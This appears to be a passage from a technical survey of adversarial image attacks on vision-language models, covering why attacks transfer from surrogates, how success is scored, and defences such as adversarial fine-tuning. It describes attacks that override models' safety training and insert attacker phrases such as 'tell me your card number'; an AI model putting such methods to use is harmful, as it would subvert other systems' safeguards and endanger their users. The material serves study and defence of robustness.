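In the 2023 evaluation by Zhao and colleagues, matching an image to a target text worked less well on all six victim models than matching it to a picture generated from that text. Yet text matching looked far stronger on the surrogate models. The table gives the similarity between the target text and four kinds of image, as measured by the model in the left-hand column. The attacks ran on 50,000 photographs.

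| Surrogate | Unaltered photograph | Generated picture of the target | After picture matching | After text matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 0.142 | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.570 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 0.094 | 0.261 | 0.239 | 0.576 |
| BLIP | 0.138 | 0.286 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.037 | 0.302 | 0.294 | 0.502 |
| ALBEF | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.091 | 0.451 |

On CLIP's ViT-B/32, a generated picture of what the target text describes has a similarity score of 0.313 with that text. Photographs altered by picture matching score about the same, at 0.302, while those altered by text matching score 0.570. The comparison favours text matching because it maximises this similarity directly, but a score so far above that of a fitting picture suggests that the attack exploits something peculiar to the surrogate.

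### Overfitting to the surrogate

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the perturbation overfits to the surrogate, relying on details that other models lack. PGD follows the surrogate's gradient and makes any change that raises the score, whether or not another encoder would respond to it.

If that were the whole explanation, text matching should do about as well as picture matching when the surrogate is the victim's own encoder. Wang and colleagues probably used such surrogates when they repeated the two attacks for the SGHA-Attack paper. The attacks scored almost equally on BLIP-2, but picture matching reached the target more than twice as often on LLaVA. Text matching therefore seems to have another weakness. Perhaps it produces embeddings that the language model never learned to interpret because they are unlike those of any real picture.

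Overfitting also shows up in retrieval. Ren and colleagues' SimVLA drops the last text change made by older attacks such as SGA. It fooled its own surrogate less often than they did but transferred better. On the surrogate, a CLIP model with a vision transformer, SimVLA pushed the right caption out of the top ten for 82.3 per cent of images, compared with 94.9 per cent for SGA. On the CLIP model with a ResNet, the rates were 23.0 per cent for SimVLA and 11.5 per cent for SGA.

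However, a weaker effect on the surrogate does not by itself make an attack transfer better. SGA fooled its surrogate, ALBEF, more often than Co-Attack did, and its images also transferred far better to TCL. A high success rate on the surrogate can come from features that the models share or from quirks of the surrogate, and the rate alone does not show which.

### Flat regions of the loss

One proposed remedy is to look for images in flat regions of the loss. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes these as regions where small changes to a model's weights hardly change the loss. The idea comes from research linking flat minima of the training loss to better performance on new data.

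A simple example shows why flatness might help. Suppose the surrogate's loss has two peaks, one sharp and one broad. At a distance *s* from the top, the loss is 10 − 4*s*² near the sharp peak and 8 − 0.5*s*² near the broad one. An attack that only maximises the surrogate's loss would select the sharp peak because it is higher. If the victim's loss has the same shape but its peaks lie one unit away, the image from the sharp peak gets a loss of 6 on the victim and the image from the broad peak gets 7.5. Height still matters because a broad region with a low loss would not help the attacker, and the 2025 paper describes achieving both height and flatness as a significant challenge.

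There is less evidence that flatness itself causes transfer. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) plots the loss around altered versions of four randomly chosen images on the classifier Inception-v3. The paper's own attack ended on flatter peaks than the others and transferred better, but the attacks also differed in other ways. In the paper's tests, an older flat-region attack called RAP succeeded on 89.1 per cent of images against MobileNet, a convolutional network, but on 23.7 per cent against a vision transformer. A flat peak helps if the victim's loss is a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's, but it may not help if the two have little in common. On vision-language models, SimVLA's borrowed flat-region optimiser gave a useful but modest gain of about four points against TCL.

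### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, tried to explain why some image attacks fail to transfer. Two earlier groups had computed images meant to override a model's safety training. The images worked on the models used to compute them but not on other vision-language models, although text with the same purpose often transfers between language models. Gupta and colleagues proposed that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal representations transfer only if the two models' representations are aligned with each other.

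Their formal argument uses two networks that give the same output for every input. The first turns an input *x* into a vector φ(*x*) and computes its output as *w*·φ(*x*). The second uses the vector *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The outputs are equal because *Q* and *Q*⁻¹ cancel in the dot product.

An attack on the input transfers perfectly, because the two networks give the same output for every input, including the altered one. An attack on the representation adds a vector δ to the internal vector, which changes the first network's output by *w*·δ and the second's by *w*·(*Q*δ). These changes are usually different.

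For example, let φ(*x*) = (3, 2) and *w* = (1, 0), so the first network's output is 3. If *Q* is a quarter turn anticlockwise, the second network has the internal vector (2, −3) and the weights (0, −1), and its output is also 3. Adding δ = (−1, 0) to both internal vectors lowers the first network's output to 2. The second network's vector becomes (1, −3), and its output is still 3.

Gupta and colleagues then let *Q* be a random rotation or reflection and calculated how much of the strongest attack's effect carries over. This share, *R*, is the cosine of the angle between *w* and *Qw*. With *H* dimensions it has an average of zero and a typical size of about √(2/π*H*), and

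Pr( |*R*| ≥ *t* ) ≤ 2 exp( −(*H* − 1)*t*²/2 )

Some of the language models in their experiments have 4,096 dimensions. With that many dimensions, the effect on the second network is typically about 1.2 per cent of the effect on the first, and half the time it goes in the wrong direction. The chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over is below three in a billion.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as the authors acknowledge, so they also ran experiments on ten image classifiers that they trained identically except for the random starting point. A single perturbation added to the pixels of 20 images worked almost as well on new classifiers as on those used to compute it. A perturbation added at an inner layer rarely worked on new classifiers, though one added at the first layer sometimes did.

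The pixel budgets may have been very large. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the smallest budget was about 64/255, eight times that of the 2023 evaluation. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the contrast between the two kinds of attack than for how easily small pixel changes transfer.

For language models, the representation attack was a "soft prompt", a set of 80 freely adjustable vectors placed before the embeddings of the user's words. Across eight independently developed models, soft prompts that worked on one model mostly failed on the others. Added text, however, transferred between vision-language models. Gupta and colleagues computed the text on two of 16 related models and tested it, without any image, on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model.

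### When attacks on representations transfer

Soft prompts transferred between models with similar internal vectors. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on three datasets and saved it at several points, which gave 13 closely related models including the original. Soft prompts computed on one often worked as well on another. At the layer they measured, the average cosine similarity between two models' vectors for the same text was above 0.9 for related models and below 0.05 for independent ones.

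This fits the results for VLAttack and VQAttack, which did best when the victim was a fine-tuned version of the surrogate. Fine-tuning changes the weights but may leave the internal vectors pointing in much the same directions, so features computed on the public model would still be close to the victim's.

The explanation of why image attacks fail to transfer is less secure, since the formal argument covers images only by analogy. Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts like a change to the language model's internal vectors, because each vision-language model has its own projector. As evidence, they altered image vectors after the projector, using only the language model to compute the change, and these attacks transferred. But an attacker who can only upload a picture cannot do this. Pixels are also inputs that all the models share, so by the formal argument an image that fools one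 model would also fool any other model with identical outputs.

Some image attacks do transfer, including the targeted attacks on commercial systems. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions and point out that those attacks often use a separate perturbation and target for each image, while theirs had to override instructions in general. They say it is unclear which difference matters. The choice of target may partly explain why some attacks transfer. Many encoders recognise a picture of sheep, so moving an image towards one gives different models similar information. No ordinary picture stands for "ignore your instructions", so an attack with that goal may have to find vectors that have this effect on only one model. The same difference could help explain why matching an image to a target picture transfers better than matching it to target text.

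### Centred kernel alignment

Cosine similarity can only compare vectors with the same number of dimensions, and it changes if one model's vectors are rotated. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids both problems by comparing how two models arrange the same set of images. If both place dogs near wolves and far from buses, their CKA is high, even if the vectors are very different.

To calculate it, researchers run the same *n* images through both models. They put one model's vectors in the rows of a matrix *X* and the other's in the rows of *Y*, then subtract each column's average. The linear version is

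CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / ( ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. If each model produces a single number per image, CKA is just the squared correlation. For three images with the values (1, 0, −1) in one model and (2, 0, −2) in the other it is 1, and if the second model gives (1, −2, 1) it is 0.

Nie and colleagues used CKA to decide which layers O-Attack should target. They ran 1,000 captioned photographs through two CLIP surrogates and two open victims, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, and compared the last five layers. Some earlier layers of a surrogate and a victim were more similar to each other than the final layers were, as with the largest CLIP model and InternVL. Image and text features also matched each other about as well, or better, at some layers before the last.

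Adding the late image layers to O-Attack raised its average success rate on six commercial models from 60.7 to 71.2 per cent, with the attack's other parts fixed and its random switching-off disabled. The rate rose from 41 to 59 per cent on GPT-5.4 but stayed at 76 per cent on Qwen 3.5. SGHA-Attack had also gained from using late layers before the final one, so the benefit does not depend on one attack's design.

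But CKA does not measure the alignment in Gupta and colleagues' proof. A rotation leaves CKA unchanged, so their two networks would have a CKA of exactly 1 even though almost none of a representation attack carries over. Their measurements illustrate this. Some pairs of independent language models had a CKA as high as 0.99, although their cosine similarity was below 0.05. (The formula they print leaves out the subtraction of averages. If their code did too, that could have inflated the scores.)

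CKA may be more relevant for attacks on pixels, because the attacker wants the victim model to place the altered image near the target picture, and rotating the representations does not change which images are near each other. However, Nie and colleagues measured CKA on unaltered photographs, and two encoders could arrange those alike but still react differently to a perturbation.

Nie and colleagues are explicit that CKA alone does not guarantee transfer. Their mathematical argument instead concerns agreement between surrogates. Let μ be the altered image's average similarity to the target across many surrogates and random variations of them, and σ the standard deviation. If a reweighted mixture of these cases approximates the victim with an error of at most η, the victim's similarity score is at least

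μ − √κ · σ − η

where κ measures how far the weights in the mixture differ from the original ones. With μ = 0.6 and κ = 1, the guaranteed score is 0.5 − η if σ is 0.1, but only 0.3 − η if σ is 0.3. This gives a reason to prefer perturbations on which the surrogates agree. It cannot forecast success on a particular victim, because nobody has measured κ or η for one.

### The limits of attacks on an encoder

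In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) distinguish two conditions for an attack to transfer from a public encoder to a large vision-language model. The perturbation must change the output of the victim's encoder, and that change must persist through the projector and the language model and alter the answer.

They compared maps of how much each image patch matters to different models. For each pair of maps, the table shows the share of patches in either map's top fifth that are in both, and the correlation between the patches' ranks. SigLIP is another image-text encoder, and Grad-ECLIP is a method that uses CLIP to find the patches most relevant to a caption.

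| Maps compared | Overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-B | 0.095 | −0.067 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-B | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| LLaVA and Grad-ECLIP | 0.223 | 0.325 |

Two random sets, each containing a fifth of the patches, would overlap by about 0.11. LLaVA's map therefore agreed with the CLIP encoders' maps no better than chance, although LLaVA contains a CLIP ViT-L. Maps based on the caption agreed somewhat better. Hiding the patches that Grad-ECLIP selected removed more of the key words from models' captions than hiding random patches did.

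Existing attacks mostly did not concentrate on those patches. VT-Attack, which pushes an encoder's patch vectors away from their original values, reached only 41 per cent of the most relevant ones, compared with 52 per cent for Zhang and colleagues' method, GDA. GDA allows larger pixel changes in regions relevant to a caption and also targets the patches linked to each noun phrase.

Their untargeted results show how much attacks on an encoder depend on the victim model. All the attacks in the next table used a CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate.

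| Victim | VT-Attack | GDA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| InternVL3 | 31.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.4% | 39.0% |

An older encoder attack in the same study succeeded on 97.0 per cent of images against OpenFlamingo, whose CLIP encoder has the same design as the surrogate's, but on about 24 per cent against Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. A mismatch between encoders is evidently a serious obstacle to transfer. It may not be the only one, because the same attack succeeded on 41.8 per cent against LLaVA, whose encoder is also a CLIP ViT-L.

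GDA's lead may come partly from a larger budget in the relevant regions. Its pixel budget averages 8/255, but its formula moves most of the background's budget to those regions. If they fill a quarter of the image and share the budget evenly, each pixel value there can change by up to about 27/255. The other attacks stayed within 8/255 everywhere, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing better regions and how much from changing them more.

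### Which explanations predict results

In each account, an attack transfers when it relies on something that both models share, but the accounts are based on different measurements. Nie and colleagues found substantial similarity between encoders, while Zhang and colleagues found almost none. Both can be right, because two models can arrange images in the same way while drawing on different patches. The patch maps seem to predict transfer less well. CLIP's map overlaps with LLaVA's no more than expected by chance, yet Mei and colleagues nearly destroyed LLaVA's captions by attacking its CLIP encoder.

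Overfitting mostly describes results after an attack has been tested on the victim. Flatness can be measured on the surrogate beforehand, but these studies do not show that it predicts success rates across different victims. Similar architecture is a rough guide to whether an attack will transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer within some families of image classifiers, such as from a tiny vision transformer to a larger one, and attributes it to similar features. But attacks between the two sizes of VLMO succeeded on only about a third of questions.

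Gupta and colleagues' account comes closest to predicting when attacks transfer. It implied that soft prompts would not transfer between unrelated models but could transfer between aligned ones, and the experiments confirmed both. The test was coarse, though, because the pairs of models were either very similar or almost unrelated, so it could not show how success rises with alignment. Nie and colleagues used their measurements to develop a better attack, but they did not test whether victims with a higher CKA are easier to fool. Outsiders can't run that test on commercial models, because CKA requires the model's internal vectors.

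Gupta and colleagues also discuss the hypothesis that models' representations converge as the models grow. If so, attacks should transfer more easily over time, which can be tested without access to the models' internals. The evidence so far is mixed, since some new versions of commercial models have been easier to fool than the ones they replaced and others harder.

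## How success is scored and why reported rates disagree

M-Attack fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 43 per cent of images in one experiment and on 9 per cent in another. Gaps like this can come from differences in the models, the attacks or how researchers define success. When a model answers in free text, researchers have to decide how wrong the answer must be, or how close to the attacker's target, to count as a success.

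### One answer, five measures

In an invented example, a photograph shows a cat asleep on a sofa, and the attacker's target picture shows three sheep in a field behind a wire fence. After the attack, the model answers, "A cow stands in a grassy field." The table gives invented scores for this attack on five common measures.

| Measure | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changed label | Any answer other than "cat" | Success |
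| Retrieval rank | The right caption falls out of first place, or out of the top ten | It falls to fourth: success by the looser rule, failure by the stricter one |
| CLIP score | Similarity between the answer and the target text | 0.60, up from 0.42 before the attack, with no agreed pass mark |
| Keyword matching | Mentions of "sheep", "field" and "fence" | One of three |
| Language model's similarity score | A score from 0 to 1 that reaches a threshold | 0.4: success at a threshold of 0.3, failure at 0.5 |

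The changed-label measure treats all mistakes alike, so it does not show whether the attacker can choose the mistake. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used this measure in a large comparison of attacks on image classifiers. One attack, BSR, had an average success rate of 74.0 per cent across eight classifiers and five defences when any wrong label counted. Its average was 23.6 per cent when the classifier had to give a label chosen in advance, although BSR then ran for 300 steps instead of ten.

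Retrieval rank depends on the other captions in the collection. A slight change to the image may push the correct caption out of first place if the collection also contains a similar one, such as "a kitten asleep on a couch", but might have no effect on the ranking otherwise.

CLIP scores have no natural threshold for success. In the 2023 evaluation by Zhao and colleagues, unrelated sentences could score about 0.4, and an answer could score well without naming the right animal.

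For keyword matching, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy assigned three keywords to each target and asked GPT-4o which of them the victim's description mentioned or implied. This measure ignores how the words relate to each other. For example, "An empty field with no sheep and no fence" mentions all three keywords but describes a different scene from the target.

Most recent tests on commercial systems have the victim model describe both the altered image and the target image, then use a language model as a judge to score how similar the descriptions are. Nie and colleagues tell the judge to give 0.3 to 0.5 for the same general theme with different descriptions, and 0.5 to 0.7 for the same subject with missing details or a different perspective. They also tell it not to penalise extra information that doesn't contradict the other description. Because the judge receives only the descriptions, every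 attack would appear to succeed if the victim described every image as "an outdoor scene".

The success rate depends heavily on the threshold. The next table shows this for VISTA, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's own attack, in the version that queries the victim model.

| Similarity needed | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
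| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

The choice of measure can also change which attack looks best. On GPT-5, VISTA and M-Attack were almost level by similarity score, at 97 and 96 per cent. But the model's answers contained at least two of the three keywords for 63 per cent of images under M-Attack, compared with 39 per cent under VISTA. On Gemini, VISTA was one point ahead of FOA-Attack by similarity but 30 points behind by the keyword measure. Answers under VISTA seem to share the target's general theme but fewer of its details.

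### Does the judge agree with people?

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked their judge against human raters on 300 answers, 100 from each victim model. Three people decided by majority whether each answer matched the target, without knowing the judge's verdict. The raters accepted 77.7 per cent of the answers and the judge accepted 79.3 per cent. They agreed on 93.7 per cent of the answers. Of the 19 disagreements, 12 were answers that the judge accepted and the raters rejected, and seven were the reverse.

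Raw agreement can mislead when nearly all attacks succeed, because a judge that always answered "success" would often be right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = ( *p*ₒ − *p*ₑ ) / ( 1 − *p*ₑ )

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side scores an answer as a success. With the figures above, *p*ₑ is about 0.66 and κ is 0.81, which is high. On GPT-5 alone, the two sides agreed on 95 per cent of answers, but κ was only 0.64 because both counted more than 90 per cent as successes.

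The check supports the judge's verdicts at a threshold of 0.3, but the raters' standard seems to have been loose as well. They accepted 92 per cent of the GPT-5 answers, although only 35 per cent contained two or more of the target's keywords. All 300 answers came from the form of VISTA that doesn't query the victim, so they can't show whether the judge scored M-Attack correctly. Agreement with people can be much worse under other scoring rules. Human raters confirmed little more than half of the successes counted automatically for VLAttack.

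### The disagreement over M-Attack

Both experiments with M-Attack used original photographs from the same competition dataset and targets from MSCOCO, allowed changes of up to 16/255, and ran the attack for 300 steps. The table shows the main differences.

| | Nie and colleagues | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
|---|---|---|
| Success on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 9% |
| Success on a GPT model | 29.1% (GPT-5.4) | 96% (GPT-5) |
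| Similarity needed | Above 0.5 | At least 0.3 |
| Image pairs | 1,000 | 100 |
| Surrogates for M-Attack | Three named CLIP encoders | An unspecified "ensemble" |

Differences in threshold and model could plausibly explain most of the gap between the GPT results. If M-Attack lost the same share of its successes as VISTA when the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.5, its success rate on GPT-5 would fall from 96 per cent to about 68. The change of model could plausibly account for most of the remaining 39 points. Other groups' results also suggest that newer GPT models are harder for M-Attack to fool, with success rates over 90 per cent on GPT-5 but under 30 on GPT-5.5, though these tests may also have used different thresholds.

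The lower success rate on Claude came with the easier threshold, so the gap must come from differences in the underlying similarity scores. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test, nine answers scored at least 0.3 and the other 91 scored less. Even if all nine had scored a perfect 1, the average would have been below 0.37, whereas Nie and colleagues report 0.452.

Chance can't explain the gap either. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* images, the Wilson method gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as

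( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

where *z* is 1.96. For nine successes in 100, this runs from 4.8 to 16.2 per cent. For 42.8 per cent of 1,000, it runs from 39.8 to 45.9 per cent. If the true rate were 42.8 per cent, the chance of nine or fewer successes in a random sample of 100 would be less than one in a billion.

The wording of the question put to the victim model probably doesn't explain the disagreement either. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried four ways of asking for a description of VISTA's images, and the success rate on each model varied by at most three percentage points.

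A difference in surrogates is a more plausible explanation. When Nie and colleagues reduced the number of surrogates in their own attack, O-Attack, from three to one, its average success rate on six commercial models fell from 81.4 to 60.0 per cent. Nobody has shown a similar effect on M-Attack's results with Claude, so this explanation is still a guess.

At 8/255, both groups measured a 4 per cent success rate for M-Attack on Claude, though with different thresholds. In Nie and colleagues' tests the rate rose to 38 per cent at 12/255, while in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's it reached only 9 per cent at 16/255. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's altered images differed from the originals by an average of 0.031 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues measured 0.028 at 12/255 and 0.034 at 16/255. If both groups calculated these averages in the same way, M-Attack changed Abdelnaby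 and Elmahallawy's images enough to expect a much higher success rate, so an underused budget would not explain their low result.

FOA-Attack's success rate on Claude shows a similar gap, at 20 per cent in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test and 50.2 per cent in Nie and colleagues'. The cause is more likely something that affected both attacks, such as the surrogates, image size or service settings, because a fault in the M-Attack code alone would not explain the gap for FOA-Attack. Both groups tested a model called Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Nie and colleagues reached it through OpenRouter, an intermediary that gives access to many companies' models. They note that updates to a service and its settings can change the results.

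Since Jia and colleagues' rate on Claude matched Nie and colleagues', the 9 per cent is the outlier. The simplest way to find the cause would be for each group to test the other's altered images. If each set of images scored the same in both tests, the difference would come from how the images were made; otherwise, it would come from the services or the scoring.

### Disrupting an answer and inserting a chosen one

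A success rate can also combine two outcomes, merely spoiling the model's answer and making the model say what the attacker wanted. Liu and Lao (2026) measured the two separately in *VisInject*. They chose seven target phrases, such as "visit www.example.com", and computed an image for each phrase using two to four open models. A pre-trained network from an earlier attack, AnyAttack, then turned each image into a perturbation of at most 16/255 that they could add to any photograph.

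The data are 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer to a clean photograph and one to its altered version. The attacked models were the same open models that had served as surrogates. The table shows how often the attack succeeded under different criteria.

| Criterion | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording changed noticeably, according to a text-comparison program | 66.4% |
| The answer changed substantially or completely, according to a language model | 46.6% |
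| The answer contained any trace of the target | 0.76% (50 pairs) |
| The answer contained the target or a close variant of it | 0.29% (19 pairs) |
| The answer contained the target verbatim or nearly so | 0.03% (2 pairs) |

In one of the two clearest successes, the original image was a screenshot of Python code. After the attack, Qwen2.5-VL-3B described a web browser and included the attacker's web address. In another case, with a shipping bill and the target phrase "tell me your card number", DeepSeek-VL invented an account number and bank details but never mentioned a card, which counted as a close variant.

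Liu and Lao report that disruption is roughly 90 times as common as insertion. That ratio is consistent with the program's disruption rate of 66.4 per cent, but the language model's rate gives a ratio of about 62. The program counts even rewordings that hardly change the meaning as disruption. It marked every answer from Qwen2-VL-2B as disrupted, while the language model marked only 56.2 per cent.

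The disruption rate also depends heavily on which models Liu and Lao attacked. BLIP-2 supplied a third of the pairs, and its answer never changed. Without BLIP-2, the program's rate would be above 99 per cent. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2's design may protect it, but other attacks have fooled that model at half this budget. A fault in the test could also explain why none of the 2,205 pairs showed a change.

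They describe checking the language model against a human labeller, but the labeller was Claude Opus 4.7. The kappa of 0.77 for insertion therefore measures agreement between two language models, not agreement with a human.

The very low insertion rate applies to this attack, and Liu and Lao suspect that the pre-trained network loses much of the target phrase. Schlarmann and Hein optimised each image directly on the victim and inserted exact sentences far more often, at a much smaller budget. The results do not contradict the high targeted rates on commercial systems, because those attacks only need a description that resembles the target picture, and many sentences can do that.

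### Comparing attacks fairly

*B-AVIBench* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for models that answer in free text, tested 14 open models on about 316,000 inputs built from 2,550 instructions. Nearly half of the inputs were images with ordinary faults such as blur, noise or weather effects. Others had altered text or probed the models for social bias. Only about 27,000 came from attacks that searched for an adversarial image. These attacks used only the target model's text replies, with up to 1,500 queries per image, to look for the smallest change that worked.

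The benchmark covered ten tasks with different scoring rules, so Zhang and colleagues counted an image attack as successful when the task's own score fell to zero. This rule is not equally strict for every task, because one wrong word can reduce the score of a one-word answer to zero, while a long answer may keep some credit after several mistakes.

B-AVIBench left out transfer attacks, partly because of the expected difficulty of finding one surrogate suitable for all the models. O-Attack has since used the same three CLIP encoders against 24 models and succeeded on about half of the images or more with each. B-AVIBench is therefore now mainly of historical interest as a test of adversarial images, though it still covers a wider range of tasks than most later tests.

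Researchers have been comparing transfer attacks on image classifiers for longer, and Wang and colleagues found that many of the comparisons were unfair. They reviewed over a hundred attacks and tested those in each category under common conditions, normally with the same surrogate, 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. Several newer attacks, including AdaMSI-FGM (39.9 per cent on average) and AI-FGTM (36.3 per cent), did worse than the older VMI-FGSM (52.7 per cent). Researchers can make a new attack look better than it is by leaving strong older ones out of the comparison. Wang and colleagues also criticise papers that compare attacks based on image transformations only with attacks that change how the gradient is used, because the transformation methods often transfer better.

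The choice of victim models can reverse a ranking. DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image during the attack, had an average success rate of 49.6 per cent, and TIM, which smooths the gradient, averaged 38.8. But when a diffusion model cleaned the images first, TIM's rate was 32.3 per cent and DIM's was 19.9. An attack tested only on undefended models may therefore look better or worse than it would in practice.

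The review's averages also include the surrogate, on which most of the attacks succeed almost every time. This matters for weak attacks. Single-step FGSM averaged 30.3 per cent and its repeated version, I-FGSM, 27.7, but without the surrogate the averages would be 28.7 and 21.7. The repeated version therefore transfers considerably worse than the published averages indicate.

Attacks given the same number of steps can still need different amounts of computation, because some calculate many gradients per step. In Nie and colleagues' tests on six commercial models, O-Attack with ten crops of the image per step averaged 81.4 per cent and took about 245 seconds per image, while MPCAttack averaged 69.7 per cent in about 79 seconds. With only three crops, O-Attack averaged 71.7 per cent in about 86 seconds. Its lead over MPCAttack shrank from almost 12 points to two when their computing times were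 nearly equal.

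## Experiments with robustly trained models

Training a model to resist adversarial images makes attacks succeed much less often, but they still work on many images, and the model usually loses some accuracy on unaltered ones. Most of this research concerns CLIP's image encoder because so many other models contain it.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning continues a model's training on attacked images. At each step, PGD alters a batch of images to raise the model's loss as far as the perturbation budget allows. Training then updates the weights to lower the loss on those images. The images that fool the model change along with its weights, so every step needs new ones.

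Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced the method that later papers treat as the starting point, TeCoA, in 2022. They wanted to protect CLIP's ability to do zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into categories it was not specifically trained on by comparing each image with sentences such as "a photo of a dog". Standard adversarial training destroys this ability. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), Mao and colleagues were the first to recognise that it does so by breaking the match between image and text embeddings. TeCoA therefore keeps the text in the loss, which for an altered image is

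−log( exp(*s*ᵧ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ) )

where *s*ₖ is the image's cosine similarity to the sentence for class *k*, and *y* is the right class. The classes are the 1,000 categories of ImageNet.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in TeCoA. TeCoA protects an image's relation to 1,000 class names but may distort its relation to any other text. Its loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, so training can change that length without affecting the loss. The change doesn't affect CLIP's own classifications, but it can affect LLaVA, which uses the embeddings without normalizing them.

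### A hardened encoder inside LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. If *E*₀ is the original image encoder and *E* the one in training, FARE minimises

max ‖ *E*(*x*′) − *E*₀(*x*) ‖²

where the maximum is over all altered images *x*′ within the budget. The unaltered image is one of these, so the same loss also keeps the embeddings of ordinary images close to the original ones. LLaVA's projector and language model learned to work with the original encoder, and they can work with the hardened one without retraining if its output has hardly changed.

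Schlarmann and colleagues prove part of this. If fine-tuning moves an image embedding by a distance *d*, its cosine similarity to any sentence changes by at most 2*d*/ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the original or the fine-tuned embedding, whichever is longer. For example, if an embedding of length 10 moves by 1, its similarity to a sentence changes by at most 0.2. The proof covers only comparisons with text. LLaVA takes the patch vectors as input instead, so they had to measure its performance.

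The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with only the encoder replaced. Both hardened encoders were trained on ImageNet with adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255, and the attacks were white-box.

| Encoder | COCO captions (CIDEr), no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | VQAv2 accuracy, no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
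| FARE | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

FARE kept much more of the original caption quality than TeCoA did. Under attack, the two answered questions about equally well. With either encoder, LLaVA still lost about half of its correct answers under an attack at 4/255.

Hardening worked better against targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six exact sentences, each on 25 images, with 10,000 steps per attack. Every attack on the model with its original encoder succeeded, even with perturbations of 2/255. When they used the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, none succeeded, even with perturbations of 4/255. Zero successes in 150 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2 per cent.

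Transferred images also failed against the FARE encoder. Images computed at 4/255 on OpenFlamingo, which contains the original CLIP encoder, cut LLaVA's caption score to 25.5 when LLaVA used that encoder too. With the FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 108.8, about as well as on unaltered images. However, the FARE weights are public, so an attacker who knew about the replacement could compute the images on them. The paper does not report that test.

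### The methods of 2026

Newer methods mostly combine the ideas behind TeCoA and FARE. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds captions to FARE. Its method, DAFT, keeps the altered image's embedding near that of the original image and also makes it more similar to its own caption than to the most similar wrong caption in the batch. Using the least similar wrong caption instead gave an average accuracy under attack of 0.2 per cent, because the model could satisfy the loss while learning almost nothing.

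They believe DAFT is the first framework to use descriptive captions in adversarial training. But QT-AFT, the method in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), apparently combined captions with a FARE-like loss a year earlier.

*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, which trains a TeCoA-style encoder and a FARE-style encoder side by side. An extra loss keeps the two encoders' outputs on unaltered images close to each other. After every training step, CARE moves the weights of a third encoder a thousandth of the way towards the average of the other two encoders' weights. Only this third encoder is used after training.

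The next table compares both methods with FARE. All the hardened encoders were trained at 4/255. The classification columns show average accuracy on 13 datasets for Nguyen and colleagues and on 11 for Wang and colleagues. None of these datasets were used in training.

| Study | Encoder | Classification, no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | LLaVA on VQAv2, no attack | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
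| | FARE | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 68.3% | 30.5% |
| | CARE | 62.2% | 47.7% | 34.5% | 66.3% | 34.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Original CLIP | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| | FARE | 58.3% | 37.7% | 21.6% | 67.6% | 33.0% |
| | DAFT | 57.4% | 38.9% | 23.0% | 66.7% | 34.5% |

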